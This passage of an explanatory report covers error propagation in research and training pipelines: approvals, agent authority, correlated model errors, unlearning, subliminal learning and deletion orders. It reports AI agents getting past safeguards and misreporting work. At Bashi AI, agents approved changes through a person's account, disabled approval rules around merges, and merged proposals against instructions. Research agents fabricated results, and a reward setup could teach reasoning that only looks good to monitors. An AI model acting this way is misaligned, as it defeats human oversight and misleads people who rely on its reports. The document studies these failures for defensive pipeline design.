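Papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted later, partly because some journals retract many papers at once. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had about three times the odds of later retraction. But journals retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, and 84% of the later retractions involved papers that cited no retracted work. Many papers with long lists of retracted references are reviews, which journals almost never retract.

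These figures alone don't show how useful the detector is for finding downstream errors. Journals leave many unsound papers in place, as the trial by Avenell and colleagues found, and they retract others for reasons unrelated to their sources. A flag from Feet of Clay is best treated as a reason to check how the paper used the retracted study.

### Lessons for automated pipelines

In a pipeline, warning people about an error does not replace rerunning the affected work. A team that discovers the bug in S could post a notice beside the script and message everyone who has used it, but the notification trials suggest that much of the downstream work would stay unchanged. A pipeline with a dependency graph can instead withhold that work and rerun it.

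If a pipeline records T's status in a ledger, a file store and an agent's memory, those records can disagree, as the four publication databases did. It is safer to keep the status in one place and have every program check it before reading T. Like Zotero's warning, this check protects only later uses, so the team still needs the forward query to find what people or agents built from T before anyone found the bug.

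The low rate of correction probably doesn't carry over to research agents. Authors have reputations to protect and other work to do, and they gain little from rechecking an old paper. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained volunteers to copy figures out of published reviews. A pipeline that has stored its inputs and code can rerun a calculation without that labour, and an agent has no career for a retraction to damage. But nobody has run a comparable trial with research agents, and an agent that receives a warning in its context may also carry on as before.

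A team also cannot assume that about four-fifths of its own results will survive, because that figure comes from meta-analyses, which usually combine several trials from different research groups. Table T has only two inputs, and the same script produced both. When one fault affects everything that goes into a result, as in Chang's laboratory, there may be no sound evidence left to support it.

Message N puts the team in much the same position as a journal, because only the partner can act on a correction. Writing to several people there should make a reply more likely, but in the trial by Avenell and colleagues more replies didn't lead to more corrections. The team should therefore ask the partner to confirm that the old table is no longer in use, and should find out what work the partner has based on it.

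## Who declares an error and who approves the repaired results

Teams usually approve a result before relying on it, so an upstream error affects approvals too. Suppose the project lead approved claim C1 for a paper after seeing method A six points ahead in table T. In the repaired table, A is only two points ahead. This still supports C1, but the project lead might have asked for more evidence if they had seen the smaller gap.

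### Approvals as downstream products

An approval depends on at least the particular result and the rule for judging it, so it lapses when either changes, even if the approver was right at the time. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) also lists new sources, requirements, tools and permissions among the changes that should cancel an approval. It recommends cancelling the affected approvals first and then rechecking only the affected work.

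A program can do this only if the approval record identifies what someone approved. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version, its hash and the time. The record also needs the version of the rule, or a change of rule won't cancel anything:

```
approval of C1
    evidence:  T version 1, with its hash
    decision:  "T supports C1"
    rule:      scoring policy, version 3
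    approver:  project lead
    time:      2 November, 14:00
```

Under the same requirements, nobody may reuse an approval for a different purpose unless a written policy allows it. A colleague's approval of the layout of T doesn't count as approval of C1.

Some software teams already cancel an approval when the approved work changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work with coding agents at Bashi AI, a financial software startup, where GitHub did this automatically on protected branches. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 proposals, and reviewers approved 83 of the 84 again before they took effect. In 29 of the 106 cases, the change only brought the proposal up to date with the main code. One engineer said that approving an unchanged proposal again took almost no effort and added little, so some of these cancellations were probably unnecessary.

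On the team's unprotected branches, an approval stayed valid even if the proposal later changed. An agent merged seven proposals there in 58 seconds, each into the one below it. Each merge changed the next proposal, so six of the seven were merged on approvals of earlier versions. Their tests passed only after the merges.

### A rule change in 312 archived records

Liu and colleagues measured what happens to stored results when the rule for reading them changes. They ran the archive's old and new parsers (the programs that read numerical limits from its files) on the same 312 research records and found that 11 would change in at least one field:

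- Six had a different limit.
- Three gained a limit and one lost it.
- One kept its limit, but the new parser took it from a different source.

The other 301 stayed the same, but the team needed to run the new parser to find out which ones they were.

When the researchers removed the saved calculation files, the old parser's results did not change, but the new parser could no longer find a limit for six records, including the one whose limit had been unchanged. A team that compared only the numbers, and not their sources, might have deleted the files as unnecessary and lost that limit the next time it ran the new parser.

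Computing a limit also did not put it into force. Three of the computed limits needed separate acceptance, and in each case the limit in use was the accepted one, which differed from the computed one.

The researchers then built 24 scenarios with four steps each: a limit, the evidence, a judgement of whether the evidence met the approval policy, and a final decision. A method succeeded only if all four values were correct and each had a current justification. They compared a method that checks content hashes with two versions of Make, one that listed the policy file as an input and one that didn't.

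| Change in the scenario | Make with policy | Make without policy | Content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New evidence, same value | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New policy, newer file date | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New policy, same file date | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing grounds for the old judgement | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New numerical input | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
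| Total | 18 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Listing the policy as an input fixed every case where the new policy file had a newer date, but it didn't help much when the date stayed the same or part of the old justification was missing. Content checks succeeded every time and ran 45 steps, compared with 47 for Make with the policy listed and 96 for a full rebuild.

Liu and colleagues designed the scenarios to trigger these faults, so 18 of 24 is not an estimate of how often Make fails in practice. They also set the expected answers in a session with the same family of AI model used for the rest of the work, so the answers and the work could contain the same misunderstanding. The 11 changes among the 312 real records come from one parser replacement.

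### Correct numbers without a current justification

In four of the six failures of Make with the policy, all four values were correct but at least one lacked a current justification.

The evidence may change without changing the value, as with method B's score of 68 before the rerun confirms it.

A policy change can require a new approval even when the number stays the same. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the limit was still correct, but the final result became "unresolved" because the approval was based on the previous policy. Someone had to judge the same evidence under the new policy.

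The records that support a result may also be missing. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) points out that missing records make a claim unverifiable but don't show that it is wrong. The team should therefore mark such a result as "unverified", so that nobody reverses work that used it without evidence against it.

An approval can be fully recorded and still be wrong. In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026), human annotators found that an automated checker in a working system let nearly everything through, even though its output was always in the correct format. Tying each approval to an exact version would have recorded the checker's mistakes without correcting them.

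### Letting agents withdraw results

The main argument for letting agents withdraw results is speed. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 results a day, and a fifth of them depend on S. If an agent suspects a bug in S on Friday evening and has to wait two days for a person to confirm it, the pipeline will produce another 400 affected results. Withdrawal is also reversible if the files stay where they are, so a mistaken withdrawal causes some delay.

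Google's experience shows that reversible mistakes can still cause serious problems. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds which code change made a test start failing. The program is right for 99.54% of tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it identifies are really at fault. The two figures differ because a harmful change often breaks many tests, while the harmless changes it identifies are usually linked to only a few. For example, 995 correct results might all point to the same 17 harmful changes, while five wrong results point to five different harmless ones. The program would then be right for 99.5% of tests, but 5 of the 22 changes it identified would be harmless.

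If Google had automatically reversed every change blamed for breaking a test, about 20 to 130 of its 300 to 500 daily reversals would have been wrong. After a wrong reversal, developers have to investigate tests that their work didn't break, using the same misleading evidence. Earlier automatic systems made so many mistakes that core library authors opted out.

Henderson and colleagues therefore reverse a change automatically only if it is more than 99% likely to be at fault. In a test on 25,137 blamed changes, their method caught 55.7% of the harmful ones, about twice as many as a simple rule based on the number of failing tests. The remaining harmful changes would have to be removed another way, such as by a person deciding to reverse them.

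### Agents judging their own work

Agents may also be too lenient about their own results. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write code and rate its correctness. When a model saw the code in a new conversation, it rated a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated the code in the next step of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. The models mainly overrated faulty code. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, so the problem came mostly from the shared conversation.

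The problem extends to whole research projects. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to existing scientific work. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. The agents had checked their own work leniently and seldom gone back to correct earlier steps. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it was also the grader, so that score may be generous.

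Requiring a person's approval doesn't help if an agent can give it. From 3 October, Bashi AI required someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. Manji, who was the technical lead, examined 263 changes from this period, and all of them formally met the rule. However, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji kept no record of which approvals reflected a person's decision.

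Earlier, agents had used the same account to turn off the approval rule before individual merges and turn it back on afterward. Another agent merged two proposals despite instructions to do research and take no action.

### Agents suspend, people and fixed checks restore

A middle course is to let agents suspend a result but not restore it. A mistaken restoration is worse than a mistaken suspension because it puts a wrong result back into use with a new approval, rather than just causing a delay. According to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), research agents often identify the main defect in their own work and then deliver the finding unchanged. Such an agent could be useful for flagging errors, even though nobody should trust it to clear the result.

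| Action | Agent | Fixed check | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restore a result | No | Yes, within its scope | Yes |
| Delete a result permanently | No | No | Yes |
| Change the rule or the check | No | No | Yes |

A fixed check could restore report K once recomputing R2 gives 68 again. It could also restore C1 if the rule only requires A to be ahead in the new T. It should not be used to decide whether a two-point lead is enough for the paper, because nobody has written a rule for that.

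Acharya and colleagues divided authority similarly for new outputs. Their model reviewer could block an output that had passed the fixed checks, but it couldn't release one that had failed them.

*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) applies the idea to whole organizations. Agents may keep computing with outdated information, but their results take effect only after a central authority has checked them against the current rules. If the agents can't reach the authority, the results stay pending. A research team could let agents rerun S and rebuild T overnight, then have someone approve the results in the morning.

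The software has to enforce this division, because written instructions often don't. Of 45 standing corrections that Bashi AI gave its agents, 35 existed only as text. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the protection settings. An agent's note that a person approved something isn't independent evidence, because the agent could have written it without asking anyone.

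Fixed checks can also be wrong. One of Bashi AI's scripts read an overall status instead of the result of the required test, and recorded that four merges had passed when they had not. A team therefore needs to test the program that restores results, just as it tests S.

### How discovery time affects the review

The amount of work to review depends on how long the error goes unnoticed:

```
affected items  =  results per day × days until discovery × share that depend on the error
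                =  1,000 × 10 × 20%
                =  2,000

review time     =  2,000 × 10 minutes
                =  333 hours
```

For one person working eight hours a day, that is about 42 working days. Each extra day before discovery adds 200 items and 33 hours of review, more than four people can do in a day. Finding the error after five days instead of ten would save 167 hours of review. This assumes the dependent share stays at 20%, but it may rise as new results build on affected ones, so a delay could add more review time than estimated here.

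The team can save time by grouping items that the error affected in the same way. One group might contain every table that includes a score from S, and another every claim that depends on the size of a gap. Or the team could read a random sample.

| Method | Items read | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 2,000 | 333 hours |
| Read a random sample | 300 | 50 hours |
| Read three items from each of 40 equal groups | 120 | 20 hours |

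Grouping works well if the error has the same effect on every item in a group. If one item in a group of 50 is different, a reviewer who reads three has only a 6% chance of seeing it. C1 and C2 could easily end up in the same group, because both compare A with B using T, and a reviewer who read only C1 would approve both. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes the same danger when a system reuses a person's earlier decision in a different situation that it wrongly treats as the same. Google's wrong verdicts tended to blame changes that few tests implicated, so small groups may need closer reading than large ones.

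Random sampling is better for estimating how many errors remain than for finding them all. If all 300 sampled items are sound, about 18 of the 2,000 could still be wrong, since a sample this size would miss all 18 about 5% of the time. Any particular wrong item has a 15% chance of being caught. The team should therefore read every item that someone has already acted on, such as decision Q, and sample the rest.

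Language models could review all 2,000 items in parallel. This would use around 375 million tokens, based on the median of about 188,000 per review in Liu and colleagues' records. The team would also be relying on models that may be wrong in the same way as the one that made the error.

### Why a rerun may repeat the error

Rerunning a model helps if its first answer was unlucky, but a model that has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake again. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned disaster responses by combining specialized tools. For each task, the researchers generated many plans with the same model and chose the most common one. On 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks in each test, the most common plan was wrong even though the model had produced a correct one at least once. The researchers also had a model check the plans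 against the tools' specifications. It corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 correct ones.

Reasoning before answering can make the repetition worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked two Qwen3 models each question eight times, with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched between 19% and 77% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The match rate was higher than with reasoning off in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate overall, but agreement between two runs was weaker evidence that an answer was right.

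A different model is a better choice, but its errors are not independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models.

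Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, then:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

For nine models from seven families, the correlation r was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even a very large panel could not exceed about 2.6 effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The models were judging whether one sentence follows from another, which people often disagree on, so the figures may differ for research results.

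Programs that agents write independently also share faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave several agents the same specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

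Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a broader study of 224 programming problems by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, found that voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, it achieved less than 30%.

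### What an independent check requires

Suppose the bug in S arose because the team's instructions didn't specify how to score a blank answer. A second model that follows the same instructions could introduce the same bug, even if it came from another company. An independent check must avoid the likely source of the error, in this case the instructions. R3 does this because human graders marked the answers without using S. A check that takes much less work is to run the repaired S on some blank answers and see whether they score zero.

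The engineers at Bashi AI similarly told Manji that code reviews were useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local computer, although the automatic check had passed.

The checker also shouldn't know what answer to expect. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes storing a study's results separately from its code and methods, so that an agent can receive what it needs to repeat the study without being able to copy the answer. In the example, the agent that recalculates T should not see the old six-point gap. It should also start a new conversation, because models judged code much better that way.

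Independent checks often cost more than asking another model, so a team may want to save them for doubtful cases. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with the result of a different checking procedure. This improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the vote was split four to three, so close votes are a good place to start. But 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts in Kohli's main test were also wrong, and a team that checked only close votes would have missed them, so teams should also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

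## When the wrong result has been used to train a model

The team fine-tuned model M on the answers that S marked correct. If those were the 740 answers from method A and the 680 from method B, 40 of M's 1,420 training examples were blank. M may now leave hard questions blank, because the team trained it on blanks as examples of good answers.

### Why nobody can take one example back out

The dependency graph still shows that M is downstream of S, but it has no arrows inside M. Training works through the examples in small batches and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch:

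```
new weights = old weights − rate × gradient(old weights, batch)
```

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight, and a single batch can slightly change nearly all of them. Suppose batch 35 contained a blank answer. Even if the team had logged the weight changes from that batch, subtracting them wouldn't remove all of the blank's effects, because the gradients for batch 36 and every later batch depended on weights that the blank had already changed.

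*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why trained models are hard to repair. Another is that training usually takes examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Comparing hashes therefore can't show that a retrained M is equivalent to the old one, and any early cutoff has to depend on tests of how the models behave.

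### The standard for unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The usual standard is a model trained in the same way without that data. Because training is random, Bourtoule and colleagues count the unlearning of an example as successful if every possible model is as likely to result as it would be if the example had never been used.

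This standard covers whether the data still influences the model, not whether the model's output is true. Suppose M had learned that method A leads by six points from both table T and a report by the outside partner. A model retrained without T could still repeat the false figure, and the unlearning would have succeeded by this definition.

Removing a false fact from a model can also leave its consequences in place. Even if M no longer mentions the six-point lead, it may still recommend method A for new projects because of it. A team could also train M to answer the 40 questions that were left blank in its training examples, and M might still leave other hard questions blank. Retraining without the 40 examples removes their influence on both M's answers to those questions and its handling of other hard ones.

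### Retraining from a checkpoint

The base model from which the team made M wasn't trained on S's markings, so the team can go back to that model's checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) and fine-tune again on the other 1,380 examples. This takes about 97% as long as the original fine-tuning, and the team also has to repeat any training that M received afterwards. It doesn't have to repeat the much longer training of the base model.

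A checkpoint from partway through the fine-tuning is unlikely to help. With the examples in random order, the first of the 40 blanks comes at about the 35th example on average, so nearly every checkpoint is contaminated. Checkpoints are more useful when the bad data came in a separate stage. If a team trained on three datasets for four days each and only the last contained S's markings, the checkpoint from day eight would save two-thirds of the work.

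Retraining also requires a list of the bad examples. The team can make one by running the repaired S on the stored answers, because the bug follows a fixed rule. An unreliable human grader's mistakes follow no such rule, and a spot check might find only some of them.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only some of the bad training examples are identified. They corrupted part of the training data for image classifiers, usually 1%, and gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted examples. Even when 80% were identified, retraining without them didn't remove the harm, because the rest were still in the training data. Retraining is therefore not the best possible repair when a team can't find every bad example.

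One method, selective synaptic dampening, weakens the weights that matter most to the identified examples, and it did better in some tests. One type of corruption caused the model to give a wrong label when an image contained a small white patch. Dampening removed this effect with only 10% of the corrupted examples identified, although the model's overall accuracy fell. But the method failed completely when the researchers had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, which is closer to a scoring error.

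### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method that makes later removals less work. It is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data one slice at a time and saving a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, let the models vote.
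4. To remove an example, find its shard and retrain only that model, starting from the checkpoint before the example's slice.

If the data contain N examples in h shards and b of the examples are bad, the expected amount of retraining without slices is:

```
examples to retrain = N × (1 − (1 − 1/h)^b) − b
```

The term (1 − 1/h)^b is the chance that a shard contains none of the bad examples. The table shows the results for M's 1,420 examples in 20 shards.

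| Bad examples | Examples to retrain with SISA | Examples to retrain without shards | SISA's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1,419 | 5% |
| 5 | 316 | 1,415 | 22% |
| 20 | 891 | 1,400 | 64% |
| 40 | 1,198 | 1,380 | 87% |
| 60 | 1,295 | 1,360 | 95% |

With one bad example, SISA avoids 95% of the retraining. With 40, about 17 of the 20 shards contain at least one of them, and the saving drops to 13%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only while the number of removals was less than three times the number of shards. They were considering privacy requests, which usually involve few people at a time, but a scoring error typically affects many examples.

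In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight removals from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 removals from a set of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals. Accuracy (counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19 points because each model had too few examples of each class to learn from. Starting from a model already trained on other images made the drop much smaller.

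Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping together data that are more likely to need removal. A research team could put the answers marked by each scoring script in a separate shard, so that a bug in S would affect only one model. This doesn't help M, since S marked all of its data. M's shards would hold only 71 examples each, probably too few, and voting is less suited to a model that writes text than to one that chooses a label.

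### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods change the existing weights instead of retraining. A common one, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step for the bad examples, so that the model gets worse at reproducing them. Developers often combine it with ordinary training on good examples to protect the model's other abilities:

```
new weights = old weights + rate × gradient(bad examples)
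                          − rate × gradient(good examples)
```

Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", or to prefer another answer over the unwanted one. All of these can take far fewer steps than retraining.

However, the unwanted knowledge often comes back. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, describes how models regained some of the biosecurity knowledge that researchers had tried to remove using PubMed articles, after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. In *BLUR*'s own tests, every set of harmless data reversed the unlearning to some extent, and data that overlapped more with the removed material had a larger effect. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory can also bring knowledge back, according to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025).

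Newer methods have the same weakness. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 in one test, on a combined measure of forgetting the target and keeping other abilities. But this method and a competing one both did worse after one pass of training on the removed data.

That test is harsh, because a model that had never seen the data would also learn something from it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a fairer comparison, with a model retrained without the data. Models treated with gradient ascent and two other common methods quickly recovered the removed knowledge. The paper's own method resisted recovery better than those did, but not as well as retraining.

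A likely explanation is that these methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the unwanted output while the original knowledge stays in place. Further training can then weaken the suppression. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training on a related topic could do this without any of the removed examples. The account covers only knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning, as M did.

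This matters because M's next round of fine-tuning may have nothing to do with S. If the research team had only suppressed M's tendency to leave blanks, that round could bring the tendency back, and nobody would have a reason to test for it.

A more thorough approach is to train a new model to imitate the suppressed one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the new model starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit the hidden knowledge directly. But training it takes as many steps as first training the original model did. A team that can list its bad examples would do better to spend that effort on retraining without them.

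### What a certificate covers

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) compare two models. One trained on all the data and then went through unlearning. The other, the reference, trained without the bad data and then went through the same procedure. For any set of possible models, the guarantee is:

```
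P(unlearned model is in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in the set) + δ
```

The same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the two models are statistically identical. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, an outcome with a 1% chance for the reference model, such as leaving more than 10% of hard questions blank, has at most about a 2.7% chance for the unlearned model.

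To get this guarantee, the method first shrinks the weights if they exceed a size limit. It then continues training on the good data, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise. The noise gradually hides any difference the bad data made.

Certified unlearning, which adds noise to a model's weights to remove the influence of some of its training data, can ruin the model. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) found that the accuracy of a small image classifier fell from 88% to below 20%, and that another 300 steps of ordinary training didn't restore it. Their alternative adds noise to one group of weights at a time, and the model loses much less accuracy. The guarantee that the data's influence has been removed depends on an estimate of how far the original model was from one trained without that data,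 so a wrong estimate could invalidate the guarantee.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why the stricter kind of guarantee can't save much time. It has to hold for any starting weights, including random ones. If 100 steps of unlearning turned M into an accurate model, the guarantee would imply that 100 steps from random weights also produce an accurate model with similar probability. Training from scratch would then take only about 100 steps, so the team could just retrain. Dolgova and Stich's method avoids this problem because it covers only starting points that are close together.

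A certificate covers only the examples on the list. It doesn't promise that the model is accurate, or that the remaining examples are correct.

### Training on the right answers

The team could also continue training M on correct answers to the 40 questions. This is a kind of compensating action, since it offsets the earlier training without removing it.

For a research error, that may be enough, because the team only needs M to behave correctly. Privacy law, by contrast, may require a company to remove all influence of a person's data. Goel and colleagues make the same distinction, and measure success by whether the model answers correctly in the affected area and stays as accurate elsewhere.

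However, the new training may correct only the cases it includes. M might learn to answer those 40 questions and still leave similar ones blank. The old behavior may also be suppressed rather than removed, as can happen after unlearning. The team should therefore test M on new questions, with different instructions, and again after its next fine-tuning. If fine-tuning M takes an hour, retraining it from the base model takes less work than these tests.

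### Retracted papers in language models

Language models also learn from published papers that journals later retract. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models could not look anything up online.

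| Model | Retracted articles it described as not retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 72B | 88% |

Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong. False alarms were rare (28 among 34,070 articles that had not been retracted), so if a model labels a paper as retracted, the paper's status is worth checking. An answer of "not retracted" is almost worthless, because the models gave it for most of the retracted papers too. They would probably do even worse on obscure retractions, which fewer people write about.

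Thelwall concludes that models can't tell valid studies from retracted ones unless they check online. A search tool could look up each paper in a retraction database just before using it. Similarly, a program could check the status of T whenever M mentions A's lead, without changing M's weights. Such checks work for facts with a known source, but not for habits such as leaving questions blank.

### Models trained on M's outputs

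Suppose M writes 5,000 answers, a filter removes the blank ones, and the team trains a second model, M2, on the rest. None of M2's examples contains the error, but M2 may still inherit something from M.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A "student" model trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

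Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation that requires the teacher and student to have started from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training on the teacher's output then moves the student toward the teacher. They didn't find the effect between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

Later studies differ on how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when the student trained through LoRA, a method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies when the system prompt (the standing instructions) matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

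Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect without LoRA in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also found it between models that didn't share starting weights, training data or architecture. They trained thousands of students with a range of settings and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than any control student's.

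| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise in the probability of naming the animal is measured in percentage points. The percentages of students depend on the settings the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary training. But a shared base model makes the effect much stronger, even if it isn't necessary.

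A team tracing the descendants of M should therefore include any model trained on M's outputs, even if a filter removed every visible sign of the error. Among these, the models that share M's base model are the most urgent to check. A model that shares the base but received nothing from M is not a descendant and is unaffected.

The link between M and M2 may not appear in any text file. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student model wrote its own training text and the teacher supplied only the probability of each possible next word, but the student still picked up the teacher's preference. The dependency record should therefore list M as an input to M2 if M wrote, scored or selected any of M2's training examples.

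Testing M2 only for M's known fault may also miss related faults. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's trait, as well as that trait itself. In the example, the team might check whether M2 gives unusually short or evasive answers, as well as counting blanks.

All of these experiments used simple preferences that researchers had planted on purpose. A habit such as leaving hard questions blank might pass on more easily than those preferences, or less easily. If M2 is inexpensive to retrain, the team can avoid the uncertainty by repairing M, having it write new answers, and retraining M2 on them.

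### Errors that laboratories found late

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an error that spread through several generations of the company's models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality and trained it with a reward for playful language, which accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

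OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.4 when it found out why its models mentioned goblins so often. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with creature words than to other outputs for the same task. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the models' outputs as training data may have reinforced it, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

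OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid the creatures, and published a command that lets users remove it. The account doesn't mention retraining GPT-5.5. The instruction was a reasonable choice for a harmless verbal habit, but it only hides the habit, and the model's outputs could pass the habit on if someone used them for training without a filter.

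In a second case, the effects of the error are harder to see. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a technical error in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In about 8% of the practice runs, the program that calculated the reward could read the model's private reasoning. This could teach a model to make its reasoning look good, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad behaviour.

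The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic knew what share of runs and which types of task it affected, but not whether it had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Anthropic judged that this and other process errors didn't pose a significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of care wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

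Anthropic also notes that Mythos Preview's early training used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves trained on transcripts from still earlier ones. Some of the first models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A complete search for models affected by a training error would have to include the models that the faulty program trained directly and the later models linked to them by such chains of transcripts.

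### Orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019, in a case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected the data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to delete models and algorithms it had developed using illegally collected user data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner's statement that the agency had previously let offenders keep technology that got much of its value from such data.

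The words "in part" make these orders a legal version of withdrawing everything downstream. Under such a rule, 40 bad examples out of 1,420 would be enough to require the deletion of M, even if M would have worked well without them. The orders don't require a research team to delete a model because of an honest scoring error, since they punished companies for how they had obtained data. But they show that a company may need to find out which models used a given dataset, and may have only a few weeks to do it.

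*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study, describes how regulators and litigants have since sought deletion in a wider range of cases. The FTC itself may be moving away from deletion. In Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador describes deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", although he says all options are still available.

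## When the wrong result has already shaped a decision

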